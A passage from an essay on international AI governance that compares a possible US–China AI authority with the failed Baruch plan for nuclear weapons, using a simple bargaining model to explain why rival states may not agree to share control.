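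The same dispute over who goes first could easily arise with AI. American negotiators might want to count China's chips before limiting US developers, while Chinese negotiators might want the leading US developers to stop first. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why AI may be harder to control than nuclear technology was. Private companies develop most of it, and compliance is harder to verify. Extra nuclear weapons are also less useful once a country is sure it can retaliate, whereas better AI has no obvious point at which it stops being militarily useful.

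### Who would create the authority

Congress can create a licensing body without the consent of the companies it would regulate, though they can lobby against it. No legislature has that power over the United States and China, so an authority over both would need their agreement, unless one country became strong enough to impose it. Bostrom accepts that a dominant superpower could in theory provide the necessary governance, but warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be harmful and dangerous while others still have significant power.

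Whether two states would agree to a central authority depends on how each rates its chances without one. Suppose a race has a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and otherwise the winner gets a prize worth 1. An authority would remove the danger and divide the prize. If both states think the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, the race is worth 0.64 to the leader and 0.16 to its rival. Any division that gives each state more than this would make both better off. But if each state thinks its own chance of winning is 70 per cent, each will want at least 0.56, and no division can satisfy both because their demands add up to more than 1.

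Even states that agree on a division face the commitment problem. A leading state that gives up its advantage has to trust that the authority will still give it its share years later, when it can no longer threaten to race. A permanent veto would reassure the leading state, but the authority could then never bind the state whose restraint mattered most.

States may be more willing to compromise after a disaster, as they were when they founded the League of Nations and the United Nations after the world wars. But an AI authority founded then might come too late. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The IAEA, which was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed, began work in 1957, 11 years after his speech. By then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain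 had all tested atomic bombs.
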